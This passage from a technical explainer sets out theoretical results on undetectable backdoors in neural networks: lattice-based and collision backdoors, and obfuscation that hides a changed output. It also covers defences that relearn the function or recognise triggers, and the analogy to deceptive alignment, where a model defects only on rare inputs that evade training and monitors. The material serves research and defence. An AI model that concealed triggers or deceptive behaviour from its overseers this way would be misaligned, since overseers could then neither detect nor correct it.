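If a certain assumption about lattices holds, no efficient tester can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers the trainer claims to have drawn. An efficient certifier that reads the weights must therefore certify backdoored and honestly trained networks at practically the same rate. Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after it is altered to trigger the backdoor can subtract one from the other to get the key.

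### The problem a tester would have to solve

The proof uses a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a random point in d dimensions, with coordinates from the standard bell curve, and z is a number between 0 and 1. Either z has nothing to do with y, or someone has computed it from a secret direction s by the formula

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1).

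The scale factor γ is at least 2√d, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. The solver must determine whether the numbers follow the formula.

With d = 100 and γ = 20, a point with ⟨y, s⟩ = 0.31 gives 6.2. Dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.2, and adding an error of 0.003 gives z = 0.203. If the whole-number part were kept, ordinary regression would recover s from a few hundred pairs. Without it, points with ⟨y, s⟩ equal to 0.31, 0.36 and 0.41 all give the same z, apart from the error.

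Anyone who could detect the backdoor could solve CLWE. The solver keeps only the points whose z is close to one half, uses them as the first-layer weights gᵢ, and trains the rest of the network honestly. If z had nothing to do with y, the remaining points are still ordinary random points, and the network has no backdoor. If z followed the formula, γ⟨y, s⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half for every remaining point, and the network has a backdoor with key v = γs. A test for the backdoor would therefore show whether z followed the formula, which is the CLWE question.

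Bruna, Regev and others proved in 2021 that an efficient method for CLWE would give efficient quantum algorithms for two older problems about lattices. A lattice is the set of points reachable from zero by adding and subtracting copies of given vectors, like the corners on squared paper but in hundreds of dimensions. The first problem is to decide whether the shortest non-zero vector in a lattice is shorter than a given length or longer than it by a polynomial factor. The second is to find a full set of independent lattice vectors that are within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible.

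Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of these problems is hard for quantum computers. Worst-case hardness is enough, because a method that solved CLWE for random points could be used to solve both problems for every lattice. Cryptographers have studied such problems closely because much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on them.

In this form, the key changes every coordinate of the input. To make the change less noticeable, Goldwasser and colleagues confine the pattern to a few randomly chosen coordinates and draw the rest of each gᵢ honestly. For an input with a million coordinates, the key could change only 100, typically by about 2 each. But the proof then relies on a lattice problem in 100 dimensions instead of a million, which weakens the guarantee.

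### Why spectral detection fails

Spectral detectors look for a direction in which a network's internal numbers vary unusually, as they might if poisoned training examples formed a separate group. The backdoored weights are unusual along s, where they lie in thin parallel layers, a distribution called "Gaussian pancakes". But for d = 100 the layers are only 0.05 apart, and together they follow the same bell curve as the weights as a whole, with a standard deviation of 1. The variance along s is therefore practically the same as in any other direction.

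More elaborate statistics also fail if they can be computed efficiently, because they would otherwise solve CLWE. Before anyone connected the pancakes to lattices, researchers had proved that a broad family of methods based on estimating averages over the data cannot efficiently solve closely related problems.

Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The classifier compares the average output of these units with a threshold. The dishonest trainer draws weights that vary slightly more along a secret direction with only a few nonzero coordinates. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input pushes the average over the threshold. Detecting the extra variance is the sparse principal component analysis (PCA) problem.

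A spectral test is designed to detect this kind of excess. But when there are as many units as input coordinates, chance alone produces directions in which the measured variance is about four times the true variance, which hides a small excess. The proof assumes that no efficient method can distinguish a random graph on n points from one in which someone has also connected every pair of points in a hidden group of fewer than about √n points.

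Both backdoors are only computationally undetectable. A tester with unlimited time could try every direction on a fine grid and check whether the weights lie in layers along any of them.

### What the key is worth

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that the cosine key gives its holder less power than an efficient outsider already has. A rough calculation suggests why. If an outsider increases one input coordinate by 1, the angle of each cosine moves by 2π times a standard random number. This is often a large part of a turn or more, so the signs of the terms in the sum become nearly random. The classifier's answer is then nearly random too, and an outsider who tries a few coordinates will probably get the opposite answer. The key changes the input by more than this, because its length is at least 2.

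The ReLU backdoor seems to have a similar weakness. In an honest ReLU network of this type, the average output grows in proportion to the length of the input, so anyone can raise it by making the input longer. The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues still hold, but the hidden backdoors leave these networks about as weak as they already were.

Bogdanov and colleagues measure how much a key helps with a different kind of attack, in which two different inputs produce almost the same output. They define the strength of the backdoor as the smallest difference in outputs that an efficient attacker can achieve without the key, divided by the largest difference that remains when the key holder uses it. The key is useful if the strength is above 1.

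### Collisions in a random first layer

Their theorem covers networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n, and training never changes A.
- The later layers can stretch or shrink differences only within fixed limits. The distortion β is the ratio of the greatest stretching to the greatest shrinking.
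- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

Random matrices of this kind are a standard way to shorten data because they approximately preserve the distances between inputs. The limits on the later layers guarantee that inputs that nearly collide at the output also nearly collide after the first layer, where the proof applies. The restriction to whole numbers is essential because, with arbitrary decimals, anyone could use school algebra to find a change to the input that A maps to exactly zero.

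The key z is a list of n entries, each +1 or −1, for which every entry of Az is close to zero. For most lists of signs, the entries of Az are about √n in size, but for the key they are about 2^(n/m) times smaller. Adding z to a picture makes every pixel one step lighter or darker but hardly changes the network's output. Adding a multiple of z changes the picture more visibly, with almost as little effect on the output. Finding such a list from A alone is hard if the usual lattice problems are hard.

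Such lists exist for honest matrices too. There are 2ⁿ lists of signs, and each has a chance of roughly 2⁻ⁿ of bringing all m entries that close to zero. With a slightly looser limit, an honest matrix will almost certainly have many suitable lists. A dishonest trainer chooses z first and then draws a matrix for which z is suitable, so a matrix with twice as many suitable lists becomes twice as likely. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of suitable lists varies little from one matrix to another, so choosing z first changes the distribution of matrices only slightly.

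The result limits the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage that any test of one model can have, however long it runs. This distance is at most Õ(√(m/n)), where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The strength of the backdoor is at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β).

Suppose the input has n = 50,000 numbers and the first layer reduces them to m = 1,000. Ignoring logarithmic factors and constants, no test has an advantage above √(1/50), or about 0.14. Since 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵, the strength is about 1.6 × 10¹¹ before dividing by β. A wider first layer makes the backdoor both weaker and easier to detect:

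| Width m of the first layer, for n = 50,000 | Largest advantage of any test | Strength before dividing by β |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.10 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 2,000 | 0.20 | 3,400 |
| 5,000 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

The distortion can greatly reduce this strength. Bogdanov and colleagues use leaky ReLU units, which usually multiply negative numbers by 0.01, so each layer can multiply β by 100. With m = 1,000 and weight matrices that add no distortion, the guaranteed strength is about 16 for a network of depth five and below 1 for depth six. The actual strength may be greater, because the bound assumes the worst case in every layer.

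### Unlimited time finds the key but not the culprit

Bogdanov and colleagues call their backdoor statistically undetectable because even unlimited computing time does not help a tester distinguish a backdoored model from an honest one. With unlimited time, the tester could search all 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ lists of signs and find the key, z. But the search would also find other lists that work as well, and searching an honest model would give the same kind of result. The tester cannot tell from the weights which list the trainer chose, or whether the trainer chose one at all.

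If investigators found a suitable list in the supplier's files, it would be strong evidence that the backdoor was planted, because no efficient method could have found the list afterwards. Anyone can check the list with two queries by comparing the model's outputs for z and for an input of all zeros. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that honest developers could use a key in this way to prove they trained a model.

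Their standard of undetectability is looser than the usual one in cryptography, which allows only a negligible advantage. They show that a simple test, summing the squares of the entries of A, has an advantage on the order of √(m/n). In the example above, the sum averages 50 million for honest matrices, with a standard deviation of 10,000, and about 1,000 less for backdoored ones, which gives an advantage of about 4 percentage points on one model. A customer with about 1,100 models from the same supplier, each with its own matrix and key, could tell with 95 per cent reliability whether the supplier plants backdoors.

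Bogdanov and colleagues also planted a backdoor in a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing. The network turned each picture into a list of numbers, from which a simple classifier could identify the item with about 89 per cent accuracy. They used the key to alter a picture of an ankle boot so that its list stayed much closer to the original picture's list than a different ankle boot's list was.

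This network was too small for the theorem to be useful. Its first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, for which the formula gives a backdoor strength of about 0.02. Bogdanov and colleagues obtained stronger backdoors in their experiments by making the collisions closer than the theorem allows, which gives up statistical undetectability. They think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail to detect these backdoors, but have not proved it.

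They also tried to find keys in single random matrices with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows. The planted keys gave results of length about 10⁻¹⁰, while the shortest that three search methods found were between 0.03 and 0.13. LLL, a standard lattice algorithm, can recover a key if the collision is too close. They tested it on matrices with up to 50 columns and expect rounding errors to make it fail on larger ones, although an attacker could reduce those errors by calculating with more digits.

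### From these networks to ordinary ones

The cosine and ReLU theorems cover networks with one hidden layer, which training does not change. Most neural networks start with random weights, but training then adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their random-feature backdoors can survive such training. The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues allows more layers, but the first must be untrained and each later layer must output at least as many values as it receives. This excludes an ordinary image classifier that ends by reducing hundreds of values to ten scores.

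Other constructions apply to more familiar networks but have different limitations. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers a wider range of models, but it requires clean models to contain obfuscated programs too, and the method is far from practical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA argument to trained image classifiers, but proves that the backdoored model resembles a clean model with added random noise, not the clean model itself.

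The random-feature and collision backdoors also need a dishonest trainer who controls the random numbers. If the customer supplied those numbers and could verify that the trainer used them, the trainer could not build in a key. (A later section covers how to certify this randomness.) An honestly trained network may still have colliding inputs, but nobody would know how to find them.

The keys also do very simple things. The cosine key reverses a label, and the collision key adds a fixed pattern that barely affects the network. The collision key's holder cannot even choose what the second picture looks like, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether stronger kinds of control are possible. A model with a hidden goal would have to choose different actions in different situations, and these theorems do not show that anyone could conceal behaviour that complicated in open weights.

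## Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A bank that cannot find a trigger for the signature backdoor still receives one whenever a customer uses the backdoor. A monitor that recognised the altered application could reject it, and the backdoor would do no harm even if it stayed in the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask whether a defender who is given a model and an input can tell if the input is a trigger.

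### The rules of the game

Christiano and colleagues model the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. They write f* for the backdoored function and x* for the trigger. The attacker must choose both the original function and f* from a known class, such as all the functions that one network architecture can compute. We can imagine a referee who makes the random choices.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D and a clean function f from the class.
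2. The referee draws the trigger x* at random from D and shows it to the attacker.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must differ from f on x*, but may differ from f on a random input from D with probability at most ε.
4. The referee tosses a coin. On heads, the defender receives f and a new random input x from D. On tails, the defender receives f* and x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects the input, and wins by accepting x or rejecting x*.

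The defender has white-box access to the function the referee hands over, and can draw random inputs from D and label them with that function. The defender never sees the other function, so it cannot compare the two directly. If f* breaks the rule in step 3, the defender wins whenever the coin lands tails, whatever it answers.

A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time, so the confidence must be above one half to be useful. The functions in the game output only yes or no. For models with longer outputs, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the work, suggests reading the output one bit at a time.

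### Why the trigger has to be random

If an attacker could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that rarely disagree, call one of them clean, and use an input on which the functions disagree as the trigger. Nothing would distinguish the original function from the altered one. Choosing the trigger at random breaks this symmetry, but only if the attacker has to choose the clean function f before seeing the trigger.

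Christiano and colleagues use the functions that equal 1 on exactly one n-bit string to show why the order matters. Suppose n is 20, so there are about a million strings, and D makes them all equally likely. An attacker who saw x* first could choose the f that equals 1 only on x*, and an f* that equals 1 only on some other random string. The two functions differ only on x* and that other string, so the backdoor is valid if ε is at least about two in a million.

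The defender then receives either f with a random input, or f* with x*. In both cases, the function equals 1 on one random string, and the input is a second random string independent of the first. The two pairs therefore have the same distribution, so no defender can do better than guessing, even though the class has a VC dimension of only 1. The attacker created the "backdoor" by removing an exception that f already had.

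Under the actual rules, the attacker must commit to an f that equals 1 on some string a. The random trigger x* will almost certainly be a different string, on which f equals 0, so the attacker must then choose the f* that equals 1 on x* and nowhere else. A defender who rejects every input on which the function outputs 1 will win nearly every time.

Because x* comes from D, the game also excludes triggers that never occur under D, such as late dates when D contains only earlier ones. (A later section discusses whether a random trigger is a reasonable model of deception.)

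### How rare the disagreements must be

Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, the best confidence a defender can achieve is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)),

where VC is the VC dimension of the class and Θ means "up to a constant factor". The chance of failure is therefore roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε, until it reaches the one half that guessing gives. As the VC dimension grows, defence becomes reliable only if ε shrinks faster than 1/VC.

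The full proof gives explicit constants. Writing d for the VC dimension, some attack makes every defender fail with probability at least ½(d − 1)ε, up to a maximum of one half. Some defence fails with probability at most 15dε against every attack. For a class with VC dimension 100, the best possible defender's failure rate lies between these limits:

| ε | Failure that an attacker can force | Failure that a defender can guarantee not to exceed |
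|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.005% | 0.15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 50% (by guessing) |
| 1 in 100 | 49.5% | 50% (by guessing) |

When ε is one in 1,000, the formula 15dε gives 150 per cent, so the guarantee is meaningless. A good defence might still exist at that value, because the attack in the proof forces a failure rate of only 5 per cent. For this class, the guarantee is better than guessing only when ε is below one in 3,000.

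### Hiding a change among unrelated labels

The attack uses a set of d inputs that the class shatters. The attacker picks one of these inputs, s, as the common one and gives each of the others probability ε. With d = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the 99 rare inputs have a total probability of about 0.1 per cent, and s has the rest. The attacker labels s with 0, labels each rare input by tossing a coin, and chooses f to be a function in the class that assigns those labels.

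If the referee draws one of the rare inputs as x*, the attacker switches to a function that gives the same labels as f except on x*. Such a function exists because the class allows every labelling of a set it shatters. If the referee draws s, the attacker gives up and leaves f unchanged.

A defender who receives s should accept it. A defender who receives a rare input can only guess, because turning over one of 99 randomly tossed coins leaves a row that looks just as random. White-box access doesn't help, since f* is the function the attacker would have used as f if the coins had landed differently. The defender therefore loses half of the 0.1 per cent of games that involve a rare input, which gives the 0.05 per cent in the table.

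### Relearning the function and taking a vote

To predict what the clean function would output on the suspicious input, the defender trains a new model on random inputs labelled by the suspect function. If the prediction differs from the suspect function's output, the defender rejects the input. Unlike a test for false answers, this defence does not require anyone to know the correct answers.

Christiano and colleagues use a learning method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. Given m − 1 labelled examples, it predicts the label of one more random input with an error rate of at most d/m. The simple learner for the temperature alarm, where d is 1, shows why. If we draw m random temperatures and hide the label of one, the learner can mislabel that temperature only if it set off the alarm and was lower than all the others that did. At most one of the m temperatures fits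 that description, and each is equally likely to be the hidden one, so the error rate is at most 1/m.

More examples make the learner more accurate, but they also make the sample more likely to include an input on which f and f* disagree. The learner may then reproduce the backdoor. The defender therefore limits each sample to about 1/(5ε) examples, so that at most one sample in five contains a disagreement, then trains many learners on separate samples and takes a majority vote.

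With d = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁵, each learner gets 20,000 examples. A learner given labels from f mispredicts a random input at most 0.5 per cent of the time. Two thousand learners would need 40 million examples in total. About 400 of these could be disagreements, so on average at least four fifths of the learners' samples would contain none.

The two sides of the coin then work out as follows:

- On heads, the defender fails only if at least half of the learners are wrong about an ordinary input. If they are wrong 0.5 per cent of the time on average, this can happen for at most 1 per cent of inputs.
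- On tails, the vote can fail only if a quarter of the learners had a disagreement in their samples, or a quarter would have been wrong even with labels from f. With 2,000 learners, the chance of the former is at most 0.005 per cent. The chance of the latter is at most 2 per cent.

The 1.5 per cent in the table is the average of 1 and 2 per cent. Adding more learners would not improve it much, because they all vote on the same input, and an input that is hard for one learner may be hard for all.

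The random trigger matters most on tails. The attacker designed f* around x*, but chose f before the referee drew x*. Relative to f, x* is therefore an ordinary random input, so a learner with labels from f will usually predict f(x*) correctly.

Ordinary inputs would make up a far higher share of what a real monitor sees than they do in the game, where a coin toss decides the type of input. If a service answers a million questions a day, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent means 10,000 false alarms daily. If ε is 10⁻⁵ and users' questions follow the distribution D, f and f* would disagree on at most about ten questions a day.

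The voting method comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data instead of the finished model. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) considered an attacker who can replace a fraction η of the training examples and knows which input the model will classify. They proved that the lowest achievable error is proportional to dη. Suppose an attacker replaces 100 of a million examples. Their learner splits the data into 700 groups of about 1,430 and trains a separate model on each, so at most 100 of the 700 models are trained on a corrupted example.

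The vote also shows how secure a prediction is. If 600 of the 700 models agree, nobody could have reversed the result by replacing fewer than 250 examples, although the majority could still be wrong. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to find the best constants, and they describe closing the large gap between their upper and lower limits as an open problem. The defendability theorem has a similar gap, with limits that differ by a factor of about 30.

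The method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time, so this defence is not practical as it stands. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the same work, Hilton (2024) argues that it is still worth studying because a slow algorithm can sometimes lead to a faster approximation. The next section covers defenders with limited computing time.

### A network with a billion parameters

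The VC dimension of a network of piecewise linear units, such as ReLUs, is at most of the order of WL log W, where W is the number of parameters and L the number of layers. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) proves this and shows that some of these networks have a VC dimension at least of the order of WL log(W/L). *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) gives a similar upper bound for Transformers, of the order of WL log(TW), where T is the model's maximum input length. A network with a billion parameters can therefore have a VC dimension of the order of a billion or more.

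If the VC dimension is exactly a billion, the guarantee is better than guessing only when ε is below one in 30 billion, and it ensures a failure rate below 1 per cent only when ε is below one in 1.5 trillion. When ε is one in a billion, the shattered-set attack already reduces every defender to guessing on nearly every input. The guarantee starts to apply only when disagreements are so rare that random testing would need at least about 90 billion questions to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

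The Alignment Research Center argues that ε would probably be small enough after ordinary training. If the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a deceptive model with an ε much larger than 1/VC would defect often during training, and training would remove the behaviour.

This argument gives roughly the right order of magnitude, but the constants matter. Suppose a billion-parameter model trains on 20 billion examples and never defects. The rule from the section on rare behaviour then gives 95 per cent confidence that ε is below 3 in 20 billion, or about one in 7 billion. That bound is still more than four times too large for the guarantee to be better than guessing. The argument also assumes that the training process detects and corrects every defection.

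However, the theorem may be far too pessimistic about real networks. The attack needs a distribution with about as many rare inputs as the VC dimension, all with unrelated labels, whereas the labels in most real tasks follow patterns. Neural networks also often learn from much less data than limits based on VC dimension require. The Alignment Research Center notes that the voting defence would benefit from this too, because it works by learning. Experiments are needed to measure the benefit on a particular network.

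### Drawing a nearby function at random

Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that doesn't learn from examples, which they call the Boltzmann strategy. The defender knows that the suspect function f′ is close to the clean one overall, but doesn't trust it on any particular input. So the defender draws another function h from the class at random, favouring those close to f′, and accepts the input x′ only if h(x′) = f′(x′). The probability of drawing h is proportional to

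P(h) · e^(−m·|h − f′|),

where P is a prior chosen by the defender and |h − f′| is the probability that h and f′ disagree on a random input from D. The number m controls how strongly the draw favours nearby functions. With m = 100,000, a function that disagrees with f′ once in 100,000 inputs has 37 per cent of the weight it would have with no disagreement. One that disagrees once in 10,000 inputs has only 0.005 per cent.

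The neighbourhood must be small enough that most functions in it give nearly the same answers as f, but large enough that moving its centre from f to f* makes little difference. Since f and f* disagree with probability at most ε, this move changes any function's distance from the centre by at most ε. It therefore changes the function's weight by at most a factor of e^(mε), and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 can change it by the same factor again. So the chance that h disagrees with f on x* is at most e^(2mε) times what it would be if the neighbourhood were centred on f. In that case x* would be an ordinary random input, on which h usually agrees with f.

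Setting m to 1/ε makes the factor e², or about 7.4. With a suitable prior, the failure rate is then at most a constant times dε · log(1/(dε)). For d = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the logarithm is about 7, so the guarantee is somewhat weaker than the one for voting. If the defender's prior doesn't work for every f, the guarantee still holds on average when f is drawn from that prior. The defender can also check a particular case by measuring how often the drawn functions disagree with f′ on random inputs. If they rarely disagree and mε is small, the drawn functions must also be close to f.

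The functions that equal 1 on exactly one 20-bit string show how this exposes a backdoor. Any two of them differ on two strings, so with a uniform prior and m = 1/ε, every function other than f* has the same weight, about 37 per cent of the weight of f*. There are about a million of these other functions, so the chance of drawing f* is about one in 386,000. The defender almost certainly draws a different function, which outputs 0 on x* where f* outputs 1, and so rejects the input. Relearning has the same effect, because a learner that sees only zeros in its sample will predict 0 for x*.

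Both defences are forms of regularisation, a class of methods that choose typical functions over unusual ones that fit the data slightly better. Christiano and colleagues explain that when ε is small compared with 1/VC, the attacker must choose a very strange f*. The defender can then replace it with a similar but more normal function and check whether the two agree on the suspicious input. In the shattered-set attack, every labelling of the rare inputs is as normal as any other, so regularisation has nothing to correct.

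Random draws of this kind also help against data poisoning. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that some function in the class fits the clean data perfectly. Hanneke and colleagues had shown that, without this assumption, an attacker can force any deterministic learner to at least twice the error of the best function in the class. Chornomaz and colleagues instead draw a function at random, with a weight that falls exponentially as its training error rises. This keeps the extra error to about √(dη), and they prove that no learner can do much better. For d = 100 and η = 10⁻⁵, √(dη) is about 3 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for dη. The defendability game requires f to belong to the class, so its better rate may not hold for a defender whose class leaves out the clean function.

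For real backdoors, Christiano and colleagues consider the Boltzmann strategy more promising than voting. It needs only one draw, and a defender might approximate that draw by adding random noise to the network's weights instead of training a new network. They also hope it could detect unusual behaviour already present in f, because a small change to f hardly affects which functions the defender is likely to draw. The theorem does not cover such behaviour, because f is clean by definition.

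## Defence with limited computation: learning and obfuscation

The voting defence takes exponential time, so it shows only what a defender with unlimited computing power could do. Christiano and colleagues call a class of functions efficiently defendable if some polynomial-time method wins the game against every attacker whenever ε is small enough. More exactly, there must be a polynomial p such that, for every δ and every

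ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ),

the method wins with probability at least 1 − δ and runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ.

The limit on ε restricts the attacker. Without it, only trivial classes would be efficiently defendable, because even a defender with unlimited computation fails when ε is too large compared with 1/VC. The limit lets such a defender protect any class whose functions have descriptions of polynomial length. If R bits are enough to describe each function, the class has at most 2ᴿ functions. Shattering d inputs takes 2ᵈ functions, so the VC dimension is at most R. By the earlier guarantee, the defender's failure rate is then below δ once ε is below δ/(15R), which is an inverse polynomial. So if such a class is not efficiently defendable, the reason is the defender's limited computing time rather than a lack of information.

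### Learning is enough

A class is efficiently PAC learnable if some learner succeeds in time polynomial in n and in the inverses of the permitted error and failure probability. Christiano and colleagues use this learner in the voting defence to prove that every such class is efficiently defendable.

The defender sets both the learner's error and its failure probability to δ/12, so the learner mislabels a random input with probability at most δ/6. By taking a vote among slightly more than 200·ln(1/δ) learners, the defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ, provided ε is small enough that, as before, each sample contains a disagreement with probability at most 1/5.

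For the temperature alarm, with δ at 1 per cent, each learner needs about 8,500 examples and the defender needs 922 learners. The defender must therefore run the suspect function about 7.8 million times, and ε must be below one in 42,500. If each learner needed a billion examples, ε would have to be below one in five billion.

### Defence without learning

A class can also be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues prove this in a model of computation with a random oracle, an imaginary public table with an independent coin toss for every possible string. Each function in their class has an n-bit key K, and on an input x it outputs the table's entry for the string formed by K followed by x.

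Nobody can plant a valid backdoor in this class. For n = 20, there are about a million functions on about a million inputs, and it is practically certain that every pair disagrees on 49 to 51 per cent of the inputs. So no f* is close to f, and a defender who accepts everything wins. The attacker may choose an uneven distribution D, but an input can be a trigger only if its probability is at most ε. A distribution with enough possible triggers must cover many inputs, and any two functions still disagree too often for a valid backdoor.

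Learning fails because, without the key, the labels of some inputs give no information about the labels of the others. The proof allows the learner 1.5ⁿ steps, or about 3,300 for n = 20. In that many steps it can write down one of at most about 10¹⁰⁰¹ hypotheses, and the chance that any particular hypothesis is at least 75 per cent accurate is below 10⁻⁵⁶⁹⁰⁰. This calculation leaves out hypotheses that consult the table, such as one that contains the right key, but a learner with 3,300 steps has about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding one key among a million.

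The original class has no valid backdoors, so Christiano and colleagues also give a larger class that has them. Each function in the larger class equals one of the random functions except on one input, and its description contains the key, the exceptional input and the output for that input. To insert a backdoor, an attacker can keep the key and list the trigger x* as the exceptional input, with the opposite output. The defender reads the listed input and rejects the arriving input if the two match. The clean function's description also lists an exception, but the attacker chose it before the referee drew any input, so a random input matches it with probability only 2⁻ⁿ. The larger class is as hard to learn as the original, so the defender could not detect the backdoor by relearning the function, but can do so with a single comparison.

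Christiano and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived. Trained networks don't come with a list of their exceptions, and real computers have no random oracle. A stored table of coin tosses could replace the oracle, but it would take 137 gigabytes for n = 20 and 2²⁰⁰ entries for n = 100, so nobody could compute the functions efficiently.

### Two tools from cryptography

An attacker can try to hide the exception instead of listing it. The signature backdoor does not hide it well enough to defeat a white-box monitor, because a monitor that finds the signature check in the weights can run it on every input and reject those with valid signatures. To defeat the monitor, the attacker must hide the exception from someone who has both the model and the trigger.

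The theorem that shows how to do this is about Boolean circuits, which compute their output with AND, OR and NOT gates. According to the Alignment Research Center, these circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks. A circuit has polynomial size if its number of gates is at most a polynomial in n.

An ideal obfuscator would rewrite a circuit so that readers could learn nothing from it beyond its outputs. Barak and others proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker goal. It requires that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, "x AND y" computes the same function as "NOT (NOT x OR NOT y)". If someone pads the shorter circuit with useless gates until the sizes match, then obfuscates one of the two, a reader cannot efficiently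 work out which. The definition guarantees nothing for two circuits that differ on even one input.

With unlimited time, such an obfuscator could go through all circuits in a fixed order and return the first that computes the same function as its input, so equivalent circuits would always give the same obfuscated circuit. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to do something similar in polynomial time, assuming that several well-studied problems are hard. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* proves that an obfuscator for Boolean circuits can be used to build one for neural networks.

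The second tool is a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without its key. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali built one from a generator that stretches one random-looking string, called a seed, into two. The key is the first seed, which the generator turns into a left seed and a right seed. It then does the same to each of those, and so on for n levels. Each bit of an input selects the left seed (0) or the right seed (1) at one level, and the final seed determines the output.

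This design also lets us puncture the key at a chosen input x*. The punctured key gives the right output on every other input, but the output on x* still looks like a coin toss to anyone who has only the punctured key. For three-bit inputs and x* = 101, the punctured key consists of the seeds for the branches 0, 11 and 100. The first leads to the four inputs that begin with 0, the second to 110 and 111, and the third to 100, so together they cover every input except 101.

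Boneh, Lewi and Wu point out that an ordinary punctured key hides the output on x* but reveals x* itself. A model that openly contained such a key would reveal its trigger, so the attacker also needs obfuscation. The Alignment Research Center suggests that a pseudorandom function whose punctured keys also hide x* might be enough for the theorem.

### Hiding one changed output

Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker makes all n-bit inputs equally likely. The proof uses three obfuscated circuits: one clean, one intermediate and one backdoored. The defender receives only the clean or the backdoored one.

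| Circuit | Contents before obfuscation | Output on x* |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, f | The pseudorandom function with a random full key K | Correct |
| Intermediate, f̃ | The key punctured at x*, with the correct output for x* written in separately | Correct |
| Backdoored, f* | The key punctured at x*, with the opposite output for x* written in separately | Reversed |

The backdoored circuit f* differs from the clean circuit f on a single input, so ε is 2⁻ⁿ. The proof shows that an efficient defender cannot tell the pair (f, x), where x is a random input, from the pair (f*, x*), where x* is the trigger, by turning one pair into the other in three steps.

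1. Replace x with x*. The attacker chose f before the referee drew x*, so x* is just another random input. The pairs (f, x) and (f, x*) have exactly the same distribution.
2. Replace f with f̃. The two circuits compute the same function on every input, so obfuscation makes them indistinguishable, even to someone who knows x*.
3. Replace f̃ with f*. Before obfuscation, these circuits differ only in the bit written in for x*. Suppose a defender could tell them apart. Someone with a punctured key and a bit of unknown origin could then write the bit into a circuit, obfuscate it and use the defender's method to find out whether the bit was the function's true output or a coin toss. The definition of a punctured key rules this out.

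The defender's advantage over the whole chain is at most the sum of the advantages in the three steps. A defender who won 51 per cent of the games would have an advantage of 0.02. The first step contributes nothing, so the advantage in at least one of the other two would be 0.01 or more. If this remained true as n grew, the defender's method would break either the obfuscator or the pseudorandom function.

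All this holds even for a defender who has white-box access and knows exactly how the attack works. Relearning fails because the outputs on other inputs give no usable information about the correct output on x*. A defender with unlimited computation could try every key until it found one that matched the circuit everywhere except on x*. If n is 100 and each circuit can be described in a million bits, the earlier guarantee implies that the best unlimited defender has a failure rate of about 10⁻²³ or less. A defender who already had the unpunctured key would not need to search, and a later section considers what this suggests about training records.

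The clean function in this proof would be useless as a classifier, because its outputs look like coin tosses. But an attacker could limit the pseudorandom outputs to cases where either answer seems reasonable. Suppose one loan application in ten is borderline and a bank's model decides those pseudorandomly. The same argument then applies to triggers among the borderline applications, and an efficient defender still loses about 5 per cent of the games. The theorem rules out only an efficient method that works for every polynomial-size circuit, so methods that work on the particular circuits people use may still exist.

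### Rejecting inputs that reach a deep leaf

Decision trees are a more natural class for which defence takes less computation than learning. To evaluate a decision tree, we answer yes-or-no questions about the input, with each answer determining the next question, until we reach a leaf that gives the output. The tree's size s is its number of leaves. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that comes after k different questions receives one input in 2ᵏ.

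Christiano and colleagues' defence finds the leaf of the suspect tree that the arriving input reaches, and rejects the input if at most a fraction δ/s of all inputs reach that leaf. Christiano and colleagues prove that this defence wins with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε is below δ²/s².

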